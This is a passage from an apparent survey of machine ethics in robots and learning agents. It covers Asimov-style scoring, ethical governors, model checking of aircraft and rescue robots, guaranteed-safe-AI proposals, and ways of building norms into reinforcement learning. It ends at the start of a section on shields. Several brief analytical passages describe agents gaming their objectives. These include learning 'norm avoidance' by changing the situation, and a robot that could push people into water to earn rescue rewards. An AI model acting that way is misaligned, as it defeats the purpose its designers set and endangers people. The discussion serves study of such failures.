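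They argue more broadly that explicit ethics makes a robot uniquely vulnerable because it concentrates control of the robot's behaviour in a few rules. Robots without such rules can also be hacked, they say, but are much harder to turn into weapons. This is convincing for the shell game, where the robot would have had no reason to model the human's interests if it had not been built to help. It is less convincing for a driverless car, which has to predict pedestrians' movements to avoid hitting them. An attacker who controlled the steering could use those predictions even if the car had no ethical layer.

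The risk also depends on what the layer can do. A governor that can only veto actions cannot produce a new hostile one, even if all its rules are reversed. At worst, it lets through everything the control program proposes or blocks everything. Letting everything through would be catastrophic in Arkin's robot, because its control program proposes attacks. A delivery robot with the same fault would be no more dangerous than one without a governor. Vanderelst and Winfield's layer selects the action itself, which lets it rescue people but also means that reversing its score could do more harm.

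### Adding up the laws

Other researchers have built ethical robots on cognitive architectures, which are general frameworks for modelling human thought, with components such as memory and attention. In 2017, Chien Van Dang and colleagues used one, Soar, for a home robot that decides whether to carry out orders for food. According to Zhong and colleagues, the robot looks up the person's health in a stored table, scores each possible action from −5 to 5 on each of Asimov's three laws, and takes the action with the highest total. It can handle only situations whose consequences somebody has entered beforehand, because it does not simulate anything. *Application of modified Asimov's laws to the agent of home service robot* (Van Dang, Jun and colleagues, 2018) developed the idea further for a robot that considers people's health when delivering food, particularly the health of elderly and sick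 people.

Asimov's laws form a strict order, but a sum does not preserve it. Suppose someone with diabetes orders a sugary drink, and the designers choose these scores:

| Action | First Law | Second Law | Third Law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the drink | −2 | +5 | 0 | +3 |
| Refuse | +2 | −5 | 0 | −3 |

The robot brings the drink, because the gain in obedience (10 points) outweighs the harm to health (4 points). Under Asimov's laws, which rank preventing harm above obedience, it would refuse.

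Designers can restore the laws' order of priority by weighting them. Two actions can differ by at most 10 points on any one law. If the scores are whole numbers and the weights are 121, 11 and 1, a one-point difference on the First Law counts for 121, while differences on the other two laws together count for at most 10 × 11 + 10 × 1 = 120. With these weights, bringing the drink scores −187 and refusing scores +187.

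Strict priority among the laws, though, makes the robot disobey to avoid even a slight harm. Suppose a biscuit is very slightly unhealthy, so that bringing it scores −1 on the First Law and refusing scores 0, with obedience scored as before. The weighted totals are −66 for bringing it and −55 for refusing, so the robot refuses. The plain sum favours bringing it, by 4 to −5, and most people would probably prefer a robot that did so. A designer who adds the scores has chosen to trade the laws off against each other, whatever priority the laws specify. *How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?* (Hajdas, 2025) accordingly describes the Soar robot as utilitarian at its core. The Soar robot can also compromise by suggesting a different food.

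Hajdas reviewed nine systems, each built on a different cognitive architecture. One of them, by Madl and Franklin, uses LIDA, which they chose partly because it is plausible as neuroscience. In their simulation, a carer is feeding a patient when another call comes in, and it has to decide whether the call is urgent enough to interrupt the feeding. Madl and Franklin used simple constraints because they found full ethical theories too hard to implement, especially when an action affects several people. Hajdas found no evaluation of the system beyond the simulation.

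Only one of the nine ran on a physical robot that moved among people. The robot used an architecture called DIARC and patrolled a building during the COVID-19 pandemic, photographing the people in each room to check social distancing. It refused to take photographs in a washroom and explained why. Hajdas concludes that cognitive architectures make decisions easy to trace but so far support only small experiments.

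### Explicit layers in general-purpose robots

Newer general-purpose robots rely on large neural networks, and the published designs use separate safety layers mainly for physical hazards. When Google DeepMind introduced its Gemini Robotics models in 2025, it said developers could connect them to conventional controllers that avoid collisions, limit the force of contact and keep a moving robot stable. For hazards that depend on context, the company relied on the model to assess whether an action was safe.

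Written principles in such systems are often instructions to a language model. In AutoRT, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, a language model proposed tasks for a fleet of office robots. The model had instructions, called a "robot constitution" and partly inspired by Asimov, to reject tasks that involved people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. The company acknowledged that instructions like these cannot guarantee safety, so it also made the robots stop automatically when the force on their joints passed a threshold, and kept each one within sight of a supervisor with an off switch.

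The limits on force and the off switch apply whatever the language model outputs, so they are governors in Arkin's sense, and like his they only restrain the robot. They cover part of the first half of Asimov's First Law, against injuring people, and none of the second half, so they would never send a robot to intercept someone walking towards a hole. To do that in an ordinary home or street, a robot would need a far richer simulator than one that moves everybody in straight lines. Some researchers now hope learned world models will provide it.

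## Proving that a program keeps its rules

Vanderelst and Winfield put their robot's laws in a separate layer partly so that people could prove things about it, but their experiments covered only four situations. A proof can cover every situation the program can distinguish. The usual method in machine ethics is model checking, in which one program works through every possible run of another and reports any run where a stated property fails. This requires a finite and manageable number of runs. Cameras and motors work with continuous quantities, so researchers check the part of the robot that makes decisions.

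### Agents with beliefs, desires and intentions

Much of this work uses belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan. The program stores the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions as entries in lists. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, which may be wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing.

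The agent acts by rules that each have a trigger, a guard and a body. The bridge robot might have a rule whose trigger is the goal of reaching the southern shore, whose guard is the belief that the next bridge square is empty, and whose body is a step forward. The agent repeatedly updates its beliefs from the sensors, finds a rule whose guard is true, and carries it out.

A guard is either true or false, which keeps the number of cases finite. An agent with two possible beliefs, "obstacle ahead" and "path ahead", can receive only four combinations. The model checker supplies one combination, follows the run to its end or to a state it has already examined, then backs up and supplies another. The checker in most of these studies, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), can work directly on an agent's program, so nobody has to write a separate model that might differ from it. *An Abstract Architecture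 for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends BDI agents for this reason, and adds that the check is done before the agent operates, so it does not slow the agent down.

### An aircraft with ranked principles

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) applied the method to an unmanned aircraft. In normal flight, the agent follows plans that comply with the rules of the air, and the designers assume these plans are ethical. If no plan applies, or the current one has failed, the agent gets new ones from a separate planner. The planner labels each plan with the principles it might violate, and the agent compares the labels using an ethical policy, which ranks the principles by how bad it is to violate them.

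An earlier paper by the same team, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, gives the details. The agent finds the most serious rank at which two plans differ and prefers the plan with fewer violations at that rank. In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off:

| Plan | Possible violations, with rank (4 is worst) |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to itself (1), hitting the runway lights (2) |
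| Turn right | Damage to itself (1), hitting a person (3) |
| Continue straight on | Hitting a manned aircraft (4) |

The aircraft turns left. The policy ignores how likely a violation is and how much harm it would do, so a remote chance of hitting one person counts as much as the near-certainty of hitting several.

The team ran the model checker on a second scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The agent turns right, as the rules of the air require, but the intruder matches the turn. The planner then offers three plans. Turning left breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2), and returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4). An emergency landing carries the same risk of collision, may hit objects on the ground (rank 3) and breaks a rule on low flying (rank 2). For each of the four principles φ, the team checked a property of this form:

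□(B concern(φ) → B others_violate(L))

The box means "always", B means "the agent believes", and L is a list containing φ and principles at least as serious. The formula means that if the chosen plan violates a principle, every plan the agent has not yet tried violates one at least as serious. The checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so any plan could succeed or fail. All four properties held. Each check explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

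These properties are slightly weaker than "the agent always picks the most ethical plan". They would also hold if the agent tried the emergency landing before returning to base, because both plans risk hitting an aircraft. The team notes that further properties of the same kind can prove the stronger claim.

The 2016 study concluded that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) lists three ways the team searched the aircraft's possible situations. The team varied whether plans succeeded, as with the intruder, gave unnamed plans every combination of violations, and varied which plans were available for an emergency landing. In the third search, they confirmed that the aircraft would land on a public road only if there was no empty field. These searches can be slow. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020)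 reports that verifying four properties of the team's aircraft took four days.

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* divides such checks into those that establish that the program follows its policy and those that establish that the policy gives the right answer in particular scenarios. The brake failure shows why both matter. In the program listing printed in the earlier paper, the ranks are reversed, with 4 for damage to the aircraft itself and 1 for hitting a manned aircraft. This is probably a slip, since the text gives the ranks in the table and reports that the aircraft turned left. But an agent that used the printed ranks with the same method of comparison would continue straight towards the manned aircraft. It would pass a check that it always follows its policy but fail a check that it turns left when it can.

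### What the checker proved about the consequence engine

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, checked the consequence engine, which simulates a robot's possible actions and selects those that leave the human in the least danger. They rewrote the engine so that AJPF could examine it, and gave it four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four predicted outcomes: the human falls into the hole, the robot falls in, the human is in a collision, or the robot is. That makes 16 possible predictions for each action and 16⁴, or 65,536, for all four. AJPF explored every combination and proved the following, where "fall" means that the human falls into the hole:

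□(B selected(a₁) ∧ B fall(a₁) → B fall(a₂) ∧ B fall(a₃) ∧ B fall(a₄))

The property is that the engine selects an action it predicts will let the person fall only if it predicts the same for every alternative. The formula refers only to the engine's beliefs (marked B), not to where the person actually is. Suppose the engine predicts that the person will stop when the robot blocks the way, but the person steps around the robot and falls. The engine has still satisfied the property, even if another action would have saved the person.

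The property also does not cover what happened earlier. In the same study, the engine controlled a simulated robot on a grid of 25 squares, with a hole in the middle and two humans who might walk towards it. Dennis and colleagues could not prove that the humans never fell in, because in some runs the hole lay between the robot and a human. They could prove only that a human was safe if the robot always had a safe path to that human when the human was in danger. Using a second checker, which calculates probabilities, they found that the first human never fell in and the second fell in during 71.9% of runs.

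The robot's first move caused these falls. It always went to the far corner, the closest safe square to its goal, before it could detect that anyone was in danger. From there it could not reach the second human without crossing the hole. The engine looks only one action ahead, so it could not detect the problem with the first move. By the time it predicted a fall, every alternative was equally bad.

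### Checking the program that runs the robot

The 2015 proof covered a rewritten engine on a simplified grid, and the original program that ran the physical robots might have behaved differently. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues narrowed this gap in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019). They wrote the ethical decisions of a NAO robot as BDI rules in Python, the language of the rest of its software, and built a tool that automatically translates the rules for AJPF.

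The robot's ethical layer has four modules. A simulator predicts the result of each task, and a planner suggests ways to intercept the human if the robot's ordinary tasks would leave the human too close to danger. A decision module chooses a task, and a recorder logs the reasons. Vanderelst and Winfield's version combined the predictions into a single number for each task. Bremner and colleagues replaced this with a series of comparisons, partly because arbitrary numbers can make the search infinite. The decision module chooses the task that keeps the human further from danger. If two tasks tie, it compares how well they carry out the human's order, and then how safe they are for the robot. Each comparison has only three possible results: the first task is better, the second is better, or neither is.

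Bremner and colleagues checked one property for each of Asimov's three laws. For example, the robot may choose the task that follows an order less well only if the other task would put the human in more danger. When the robot had two tasks to choose from, each check covered 1,192 states and took less than a minute. When it had three, the researchers stopped their first attempt after a week.

Much of that search went into impossible cases, in which task 1 was safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. After the team added the assumption that such cycles never occur, the checks covered 1,708,076 states and succeeded in 64 to 76 hours. Without this assumption, the checker quickly found cases where the module chose no task because none was best.

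Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks sufficient because the planner suggests three. But in their rescue experiments, the robot compared five tasks because it also considered the two objects in the room as destinations. The same reasoning probably extends to five tasks, since the module compares them in pairs, but the model checking did not show this.

### What lies outside the proof

Michael Fisher, who worked on all these studies, says in a 2015 talk that verifying the agent establishes what a system tries to do and why, but not what it does. The proof doesn't check whether the agent's beliefs are true. Charisi and colleagues point out that the aircraft relies on other components to identify which principles each plan might violate. If those components miss the people in a field, the agent will choose to land there even though it is following its rules correctly.

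The proof also covers only the agent's commands, not whether the hardware carries them out. If an aircraft's brakes have failed, it may skid straight ahead even though the agent has commanded a left turn. Engineers can test steering and motors with established methods, but they must also show that the verified agent and the tested hardware work together. In one of Bremner's experiments, the simulator's estimate of how long the robots would take to move was wrong, so the robot met the "human" from the side instead of on the predicted path. The rescue still succeeded, partly because the robot kept revising its plan.

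Assumptions about the environment, such as the absence of cycles, may also be wrong. Bremner and colleagues describe how to turn these assumptions into a monitor that detects when the running system violates one. The robot can then react, but it is operating outside the conditions the proof covered.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious programme would extend the proof from an agent's choices to their effects on the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose systems with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that holds relative to the world model. They argue that above some threshold of risk or capability,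 developers should have to provide evidence this strong, because society already demands high safety standards for critical infrastructure.

The specification for the bridge robot might require the chance of pushing anyone during 1,000 crossings to be below 1%. If the world model included the detector's 2% miss rate and 100 meetings with people, the verifier would reject the robot, because the chance of it pushing someone would be about 87%. The robot would pass only if the detector missed no more than about one person in 10,000.

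The hard part is showing that the model is true. To establish such a low miss rate with 95% confidence, testers would need about 30,000 meetings without a miss, plus separate evidence for dusk. Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues more broadly that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can yet model the physical world in enough detail to support strong guarantees. Designers can make a model deliberately pessimistic, but the verifier may then reject every useful robot.

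### Cheaper proofs, and specifications

The clearest progress so far is in proofs about software, where the rules of the programming language supply most of the world model. Such proofs used to take a huge amount of labor. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Language models can now write some of these proofs, which greatly reduces the labor required.

Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that language models suit this work despite their mistakes because a small, verified program checks every proof and rejects the invalid ones, so the model can keep trying. *Can we secure AI with formal methods*, a newsletter from late 2025, reports a benchmark in which models had to write programs and prove them correct. The models succeeded in 27% of tasks in the language Lean and 82% in Dafny. On the narrower task of verifying programs in Dafny, the success rate had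 risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

Proofs that take less computation could remove some of the limits in the robot studies. A model checker has to run a new search for each number of tasks, whereas a general proof could show that the decision module chooses correctly among any number of tasks, provided that the comparisons contain no cycles.

Ethical rules are harder to specify than technical properties such as the absence of memory errors. Programmers agree on what a memory error is, and the same definition serves for thousands of programs. "Do not harm people" has no such definition, and if the specification is wrong, a proof checker will still accept a valid proof that the program meets it. Language models can draft specifications and translate formulas into ordinary sentences for people to review, but reviewers can miss errors in a model that seems straightforward, as the smart home's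 developers did before their system refused to evacuate.

Proofs that take little effort can still help people find such mistakes, because developers can check many simple requirements alongside the full ethical theory. The smart home's developers tried to verify that the house would always evacuate its occupants in a fire, day or night. Occupants can understand and approve that requirement without knowing about double effect, and a model that rules out evacuation in the dark fails it.

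## Putting principles into the objective of a learning agent

Unlike the decision module that Bremner and colleagues verified, a reinforcement learner usually contains no rules that a model checker can examine. Its behaviour comes from training, so designers have to put a principle into the training objective. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a review of the field, found that many systems encode their ethics this way. Some add an ethical reward to the task reward, while others penalise or constrain unethical behaviour.

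There are four main ways to put principles into a learning agent's objective. Let V₀(π) be the expected discounted reward that policy π earns from its task, and let V_N(π) be the same quantity for the norms, with a penalty for each violation. Let C(π) be the expected number of violations per episode (one run of the task).

| Method | What training looks for |
|---|---|
| Weighted reward | The policy with the highest V₀(π) + w·V_N(π) |
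| Cap on expected violations | The policy with the highest V₀(π) among those with C(π) ≤ d |
| Strict priority | The policy with the highest V₀(π) among those with the highest possible V_N(π) |
| Limit on policies | The policy with the highest V₀(π) among those that pass a test ρ(π) |

### What a rescue has to be worth

Suppose the bridge robot is about to deliver its package when it detects a drowning person. Delivering now earns 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the robot makes a detour, it completes the rescue after 2 steps and the delivery after 5. With a reward of w for the rescue, the detour is worth 0.9²w + 0.9⁵, which is better than delivering now only if

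w > (1 − 0.9⁵) / 0.9² ≈ 0.51.

If the detour prevents the delivery, perhaps because the recipient leaves, w must exceed 1 / 0.9², or about 1.23. A designer who considered only the first situation might set w to 0.6, and the robot would then let the person drown in the second.

The required reward also grows with distance. If the rescue takes 10 steps and forfeits the delivery, w must exceed 2.87, and if it takes 30 steps, w must exceed 23.6. These thresholds also depend on the task reward, so if the designers later raise the reward for delivery to 10, every threshold rises tenfold even though the ethical principle is the same.

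*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), an early example, took its ethical signal from data on human behaviour. It covered only choices that don't depend on the agent's task, such as helping injured people or avoiding animals on the road. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021) knew of no earlier work on weighted rewards that could guarantee ethical behaviour, so in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* they worked out how to choose a weight that guarantees it.

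### Ethical embedding

Their method, ethical embedding, starts with three separate rewards. R₀ is for the task, R_N penalises violations of norms, and R_E rewards praiseworthy actions. A policy is ethical if no other policy does better on either R_N or R_E. It is ethical-optimal if it also earns the most from the task among the ethical policies, which is a form of strict priority. The agent then trains on a single reward:

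R₀ + w(R_N + R_E)

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that if the environment is finite and at least one ethical policy exists, some weight w makes every optimal policy ethical-optimal. An unethical policy may get more task reward, but it gets less ethical reward, so a large enough weight makes it worse than an ethical policy. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so the largest weight needed to rule out any one unethical policy rules out all of them. Their algorithm first computes the policies that are optimal for at least one weight, then finds the weight above which the ethical-optimal policy has the highest value in every state.

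They demonstrate the method on a game in which litter blocks an agent's way. The agent earns 20 at its goal and −1 at every other step. It also gets −10 for throwing the litter at another agent and +10 for putting it in a bin. Three policies are optimal for some weight:

| What the agent does | Task | Penalties | Praise | Optimal when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the litter at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | Below 0.24 |
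| Avoids the other agent but does not use the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | Between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Puts the litter in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | Above 0.7 |

At w = 0.7 the last two policies tie, since 0.59 + 0.7 × 2.4 = 2.27, so the algorithm chooses a slightly higher weight, such as 0.71. An agent trained with a standard trial-and-error method in the resulting environment learned to use the bin. Mayoral-Macau, in *Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments*, stresses that this approach changes the environment, not the learning algorithm.

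The theorem's condition excludes some of the hardest cases. When the person on the bridge blocks the way to the person in the water, a policy that never pushes anyone may miss a rescue that a policy that allows pushing would make. No policy is then best on both R_N and R_E, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The same problem arises if the robot could earn extra praise by pushing people into the water and pulling them out again.

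Finding the weight also requires a model of the environment small enough to analyse. Rodriguez-Soto, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) note that a multi-agent version works only on small problems, and they extend it with deep reinforcement learning.

### Caps and strict priority

To choose a weight, designers have to set an exchange rate between packages and people. A cap instead requires them to decide how many violations they will accept. The resulting problem is called a constrained MDP, and a common way to solve it is to let the program find the weight itself. The agent trains on the reward r − λc, where c is the number of violations in a step. After each round of training, the program updates λ:

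λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d))

Here Ĉ is the recent average number of violations per episode, d is the cap and η is a small step size. The penalty λ rises when Ĉ exceeds the cap and falls when Ĉ is below it. This is called the Lagrangian method.

A cap also permits violations up to its limit. If the robot's cap is one push per 100 crossings and pushing people saves time, the best policy may be to push someone about once every 100 crossings.

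Strict priority, also called lexicographic ordering, removes this allowance. For each action, the agent learns to estimate separately the violations that will follow and the task reward. It keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then takes the one with the highest expected reward.

However, the estimates are never exact. Two harmless actions might have estimates of 0.0001 and 0.0003 violations, and the agent would then take the first even if it were much slower. Designers can avoid this by treating small differences as ties, but small risks add up. If the agent accepts an extra risk of 0.5% at each of 100 steps, the chance of at least one violation is about 39%.

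### Rare disasters

An agent that breaks a norm once in each of ten episodes has the same average as one that breaks it ten times in a single episode. A cap on the average therefore can't tell them apart. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, argue that this is wrong for ethical norms, because good conduct in one episode does not undo harm in another. They give each episode its own score:

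u = g(v)·R − ρv

R is the episode's total task reward, v is its number of violations and ρ is the penalty per violation. The factor g(v) is close to 1 when v is within a limit k and close to 0 when v exceeds it. With k = 1 and ρ = 1, an episode with a task reward of 34 scores about 33 if it has one violation and about −2 if it has two. The program scores each episode separately, then averages the scores.

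Singh and colleagues compared this method with weights, Lagrangian caps and simple penalties in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and builds tools. In their main test, killing a cow, bat or snail violated a norm, but the agent could farm plants for food instead. Without ethical training, it scored 37 and killed at least one of these animals in 95% of games. Agents that almost never killed scored about 31 or 32, whichever method they used, so obeying the norm lowered the score by about 16%.

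On average scores and violation rates, the methods were indistinguishable. Singh and colleagues then compared the distribution of kills among agents with similar average scores:

| Training method | Average score | Games with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 1 for each game | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Cap of 0.5 on the average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
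| Weighted reward, w = 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The weighted agent's result is partly due to its overall violation rate, which was almost twice that of the other two agents. Another weighted agent, with a score of 32.9, averaged only 1.18 kills in its worst games. Comparing the budget with the cap is fairer, and the difference between them was small. The budget also worked as an allowance, since the agent with one killed an animal in about half its games.

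In a second test, each unit of wood beyond the first eight counted as a violation. The agent with a budget of one violation exceeded it in 10% of games, while the capped agent with the closest score had more than one violation in 55%. But this capped agent must have averaged more than one violation per game, so either its cap was looser than the other agent's budget or training failed to enforce it. The difference in percentages is therefore weaker evidence for the argument about averages than it appears.

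A third norm prohibited killing hostile creatures from more than five squares away. The agent without ethical training hardly ever did this, so the test could not show whether any method worked. The norm also specifies proportionate force poorly, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, because it prohibits killing a distant archer who is shooting at the agent.

### Limiting which policies are allowed

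Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, keep ethics out of the reward altogether. They object that small changes to an objective can cause large changes in behaviour. The litter game illustrates this, because moving the weight from 0.23 to 0.25 determines whether the agent throws litter at someone. They instead define a moral principle ρ as a test that each policy either passes or fails, and look for the best policy that passes. They offer three such tests:

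- The policy must have no chance of entering a forbidden state. This test represents divine command theory, on which an act is wrong if a divine being forbids it.
- Neglecting a duty carries a penalty, and the expected total must not exceed a tolerance τ. This represents Ross's prima facie duties.
- The policy may take only actions that match the examples of morally admirable agents. This represents virtue ethics.

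The second test is another cap on an average, so it doesn't exclude rare disasters either.

Svegliato and colleagues find the best policy by solving for μ(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The test for forbidden states becomes T(s, a, f)·μ(s, a) = 0 for every state s, action a and forbidden state f, where T(s, a, f) is the probability that taking a in s leads to f. This means the agent never takes an action that could lead to a forbidden state. The task reward and all three tests are linear in μ, so standard linear programming finds the exact optimum. The method requires the transition probabilities beforehand, so it is planning rather than learning by trial and error.

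Such an absolute test needs careful wording. If the designers of the bridge robot forbid every state with a person in the water, no policy can pass, because people can fall in by chance whatever the robot does. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable and advise developers to reconsider its moral implications. The designers could instead record who caused each fall and forbid only the states in which the robot has pushed somebody.

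Svegliato and colleagues also define a "price of morality", the largest difference, over all states, between the value of the best policy and the value of the best permitted policy. In the earlier rescue example, a duty to rescue makes this difference 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41, if the robot can still deliver the package, and 1 if it can't. In their simulations of self-driving cars, the method produced optimal behaviour that met the moral requirements. They also asked planning and robotics experts to build systems with it, and the experts made fewer errors and needed less time than when they modified the decision model directly.

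Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write the test as a logical formula with probabilities. For example, P≥0.85(¬hazard U goal) means that the agent has at least an 85% chance of reaching its goal without entering a hazard first. Their algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the formula and goes through the states one at a time. In each state, it discards actions whose chance of satisfying the formula is below the threshold, then switches to the most rewarding remaining action if that improves the policy.

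The paper presents a proof that the algorithm ends with a permitted policy that changing a single action cannot improve. This is only a local optimum, because changing several actions at once might do better. In one test with six states, the best permitted policy was worth 78.7, but the algorithm stopped at one worth 26.0. Adding random exploration helped, although with a different norm the algorithm found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

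The proof also appears to have a gap. The norm concerns the probability of success from the starting state, but the printed algorithm checks each action's probability of success from the state in which the agent takes it. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and the agent has a 60% chance of reaching a junction and otherwise fails. If its current action at the junction succeeds 90% of the time, its chance of success from the start is 54%. A more rewarding action that succeeds 50% of the time would pass the check, but it would lower the chance from the start to 30%, below the threshold. Checking the probability from the start after every change would close this gap.

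### Norms that depend on the past

Some norms concern the order of events. Makarova and Abbas imagine a care robot that should normally serve breakfast after a shower and give medication after breakfast, except on fasting days. An ordinary policy chooses actions from the current state alone, so it can follow such norms only if the state records what has already happened.

De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, solve this with a "restraining bolt", named after the device that limits droids' actions in *Star Wars*. The bolt is a set of pairs (φ, r), where φ is a formula about a sequence of events and r is the reward for satisfying it. A program turns each formula into an automaton, which moves between a finite number of states as events occur. Its current state q shows how far the agent has got in satisfying the formula. The bolt gives the agent q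 along with the extra rewards, so the policy can depend on both s and q. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that standard learning algorithms can solve the resulting problem.

In the restraining bolt example, a robot at a party has to serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. The bolt needs to identify the guests, their ages and what they have received, but the robot's sensors don't need to. If the guests stay in their places, for instance, the robot can learn from the rewards which places not to take beer to.

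A restraining bolt is still a weighted method. The agent learns to conform "as much as possible", and designers need to know roughly how large its other rewards are to choose the reward r. In the worst case, the size of the automaton also grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

The automaton does make it possible to express duties that arise after a violation, like those in Chisholm's puzzle. Suppose the bridge robot must rescue anyone it pushes into the water. The ordinary state shows that someone is in the water but not why. An automaton can distinguish three situations: the robot has pushed nobody, it has pushed someone it hasn't yet rescued, or it has made the rescue. The bolt can then impose a penalty for every step in the second situation, which encourages a quick rescue. Rewarding the rescue instead could encourage the robot to push people in so that it can rescue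 them. If a push carries a penalty of 1 and a rescue two steps later brings a reward of 1.5, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the robot gains about 0.2 by doing both.

Emery Neufeld has developed related methods for norms. In Neufeld's norm-guided learner, as Alcaraz describes it, the environment labels each state the agent visits. Constitutive norms, which define what counts as what, then determine whether the agent has committed a violation. For instance, entering an occupied bridge square might count as pushing someone. The agent uses this information to learn a policy that prioritizes the norms.

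Neufeld, Agata Ciabattoni and Radu Florin Tulcan later adapted restraining bolts to legal, social and ethical norms. In their first version, designers had to find the weights by trial and error and retrain the agent whenever a norm changed. In 2025 they made each norm a separate objective, which let them rank the norms, calculate suitable weights and update the norms more easily. The new version also has formal guarantees about minimising norm violations.

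### A switch between two policies

Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues used separate policies for the task and the norm in a version of the video game *Pac-Man*, where a player can temporarily make the ghosts vulnerable and eat them for points. One policy learned to maximise its score. The other learned from demonstrations by a player who avoided eating ghosts, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. A third component, which also learned from experience, chose which policy made the move at each step. The designers could set how strongly this component favoured the demonstrated constraint.

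The combined agent learned to score well, to follow the demonstrated constraint, and to mix the two policies in complex ways. The switch shows which policy chose each move, so if Pac-Man eats a ghost, a developer can check whether the point-maximizing policy was in control. The norm itself is harder to inspect because "do not eat ghosts" exists only in the demonstrations and in what the second policy learned from them. The switch also doesn't guarantee compliance, since it can select the point-maximizing policy when a ghost is nearby.

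### Conflicts and readability

These methods settle conflicts between norms in different ways, and they also differ in how much of the decision people can read beforehand:

| Method | What settles a conflict | What people can read |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted reward | The sizes of the rewards and how soon they arrive | The weights |
| Caps | How many violations of each norm the designers allow | The number allowed for each norm |
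| Strict priority | The ranking of the norms, however small the violation | The ranking |
| Limit on policies | The test, which may leave no permitted policy | The test |
| Restraining bolt | The rewards attached to the formulas | The formulas and their rewards |
| Pac-Man switch | The switch and the demonstrations | Which policy made each move |

According to *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025), giving each value its own reward makes trade-offs explicit. It makes the numbers explicit, but not necessarily the behaviour they produce. In the litter game, nobody could tell from a weight of 0.6 that the agent would spare the other agent but not use the bin. People outside the project can discuss a ranking or a cap more easily, because it directly expresses a decision about the norms.

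People may also disagree about which ethical theory the rewards should represent. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) considers adding up the rewards from several theories, weighted by how likely the designers think each theory is to be correct. This works only if the theories' rewards are on the same scale. If they aren't, multi-objective learning can find the efficient trade-offs but can't determine which one to use.

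Replacing a written rule with a learned copy can also introduce errors that reading the original rule would not reveal. Singh and colleagues trained a network to reproduce their written preference for fewer violations. For the norm about hostile creatures, no game in the training data had more than one violation. When the task reward was 40, the network scored a game with three violations at −21.9 and a game with one violation at −26.2, so it ranked the worse game higher.

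### The policy that training actually finds

The guarantee of ethical embedding applies to optimal policies, and Dargasz points out that an agent benefits from it only once it has learned a policy close enough to the optimum. In the litter game with a weight of 0.71, using the bin is worth 0.59 + 0.71 × 2.4, or about 2.29, and not using it is worth 2.27. An agent could therefore come within about 1% of the optimum without ever using the bin.

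This happens because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues choose the smallest weight that works, to interfere with the agent's task as little as possible. With a weight of 10, using the bin would be worth 24.59 and leaving the litter would still be worth 2.27, so an agent that never used the bin would be far from the optimum. But the task would contribute only 0.59 of the 24.59, so small errors in learning could hide the difference between a fast route and a slow one, and the agent might never learn to take the faster one.

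Approximations that make training practical can change what the agent learns. Singh and colleagues divide each episode's score into rewards for individual steps so that a standard algorithm can learn from it. These rewards add up exactly to the episode's score only if future rewards are not discounted. With the discount factor of 0.99 that they used in most runs, they measured a bias of up to 3 or 4 points in the average task score, which is more than half of the drop in score when the agents stopped killing animals.

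A policy that is optimal for the written objective can still defeat the purpose of a norm. An agent may learn norm avoidance, in which it changes the situation so that the norm no longer applies. Raising the penalty for violations does not prevent this, because the agent never violates the norm.

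## Blocking forbidden actions while the agent runs

Designers can also leave a trained policy unchanged and check each action just before the agent takes it. Arkin's governor checked attacks this way. But checking only the next action may catch a problem too late, because some violations become unavoidable several steps before they happen. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge. The paper's method identifies beforehand the states that the agent could not safely get out of, and its shield blocks every action that might lead to one.

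### A shield for the bridge

Building a shield takes four steps:

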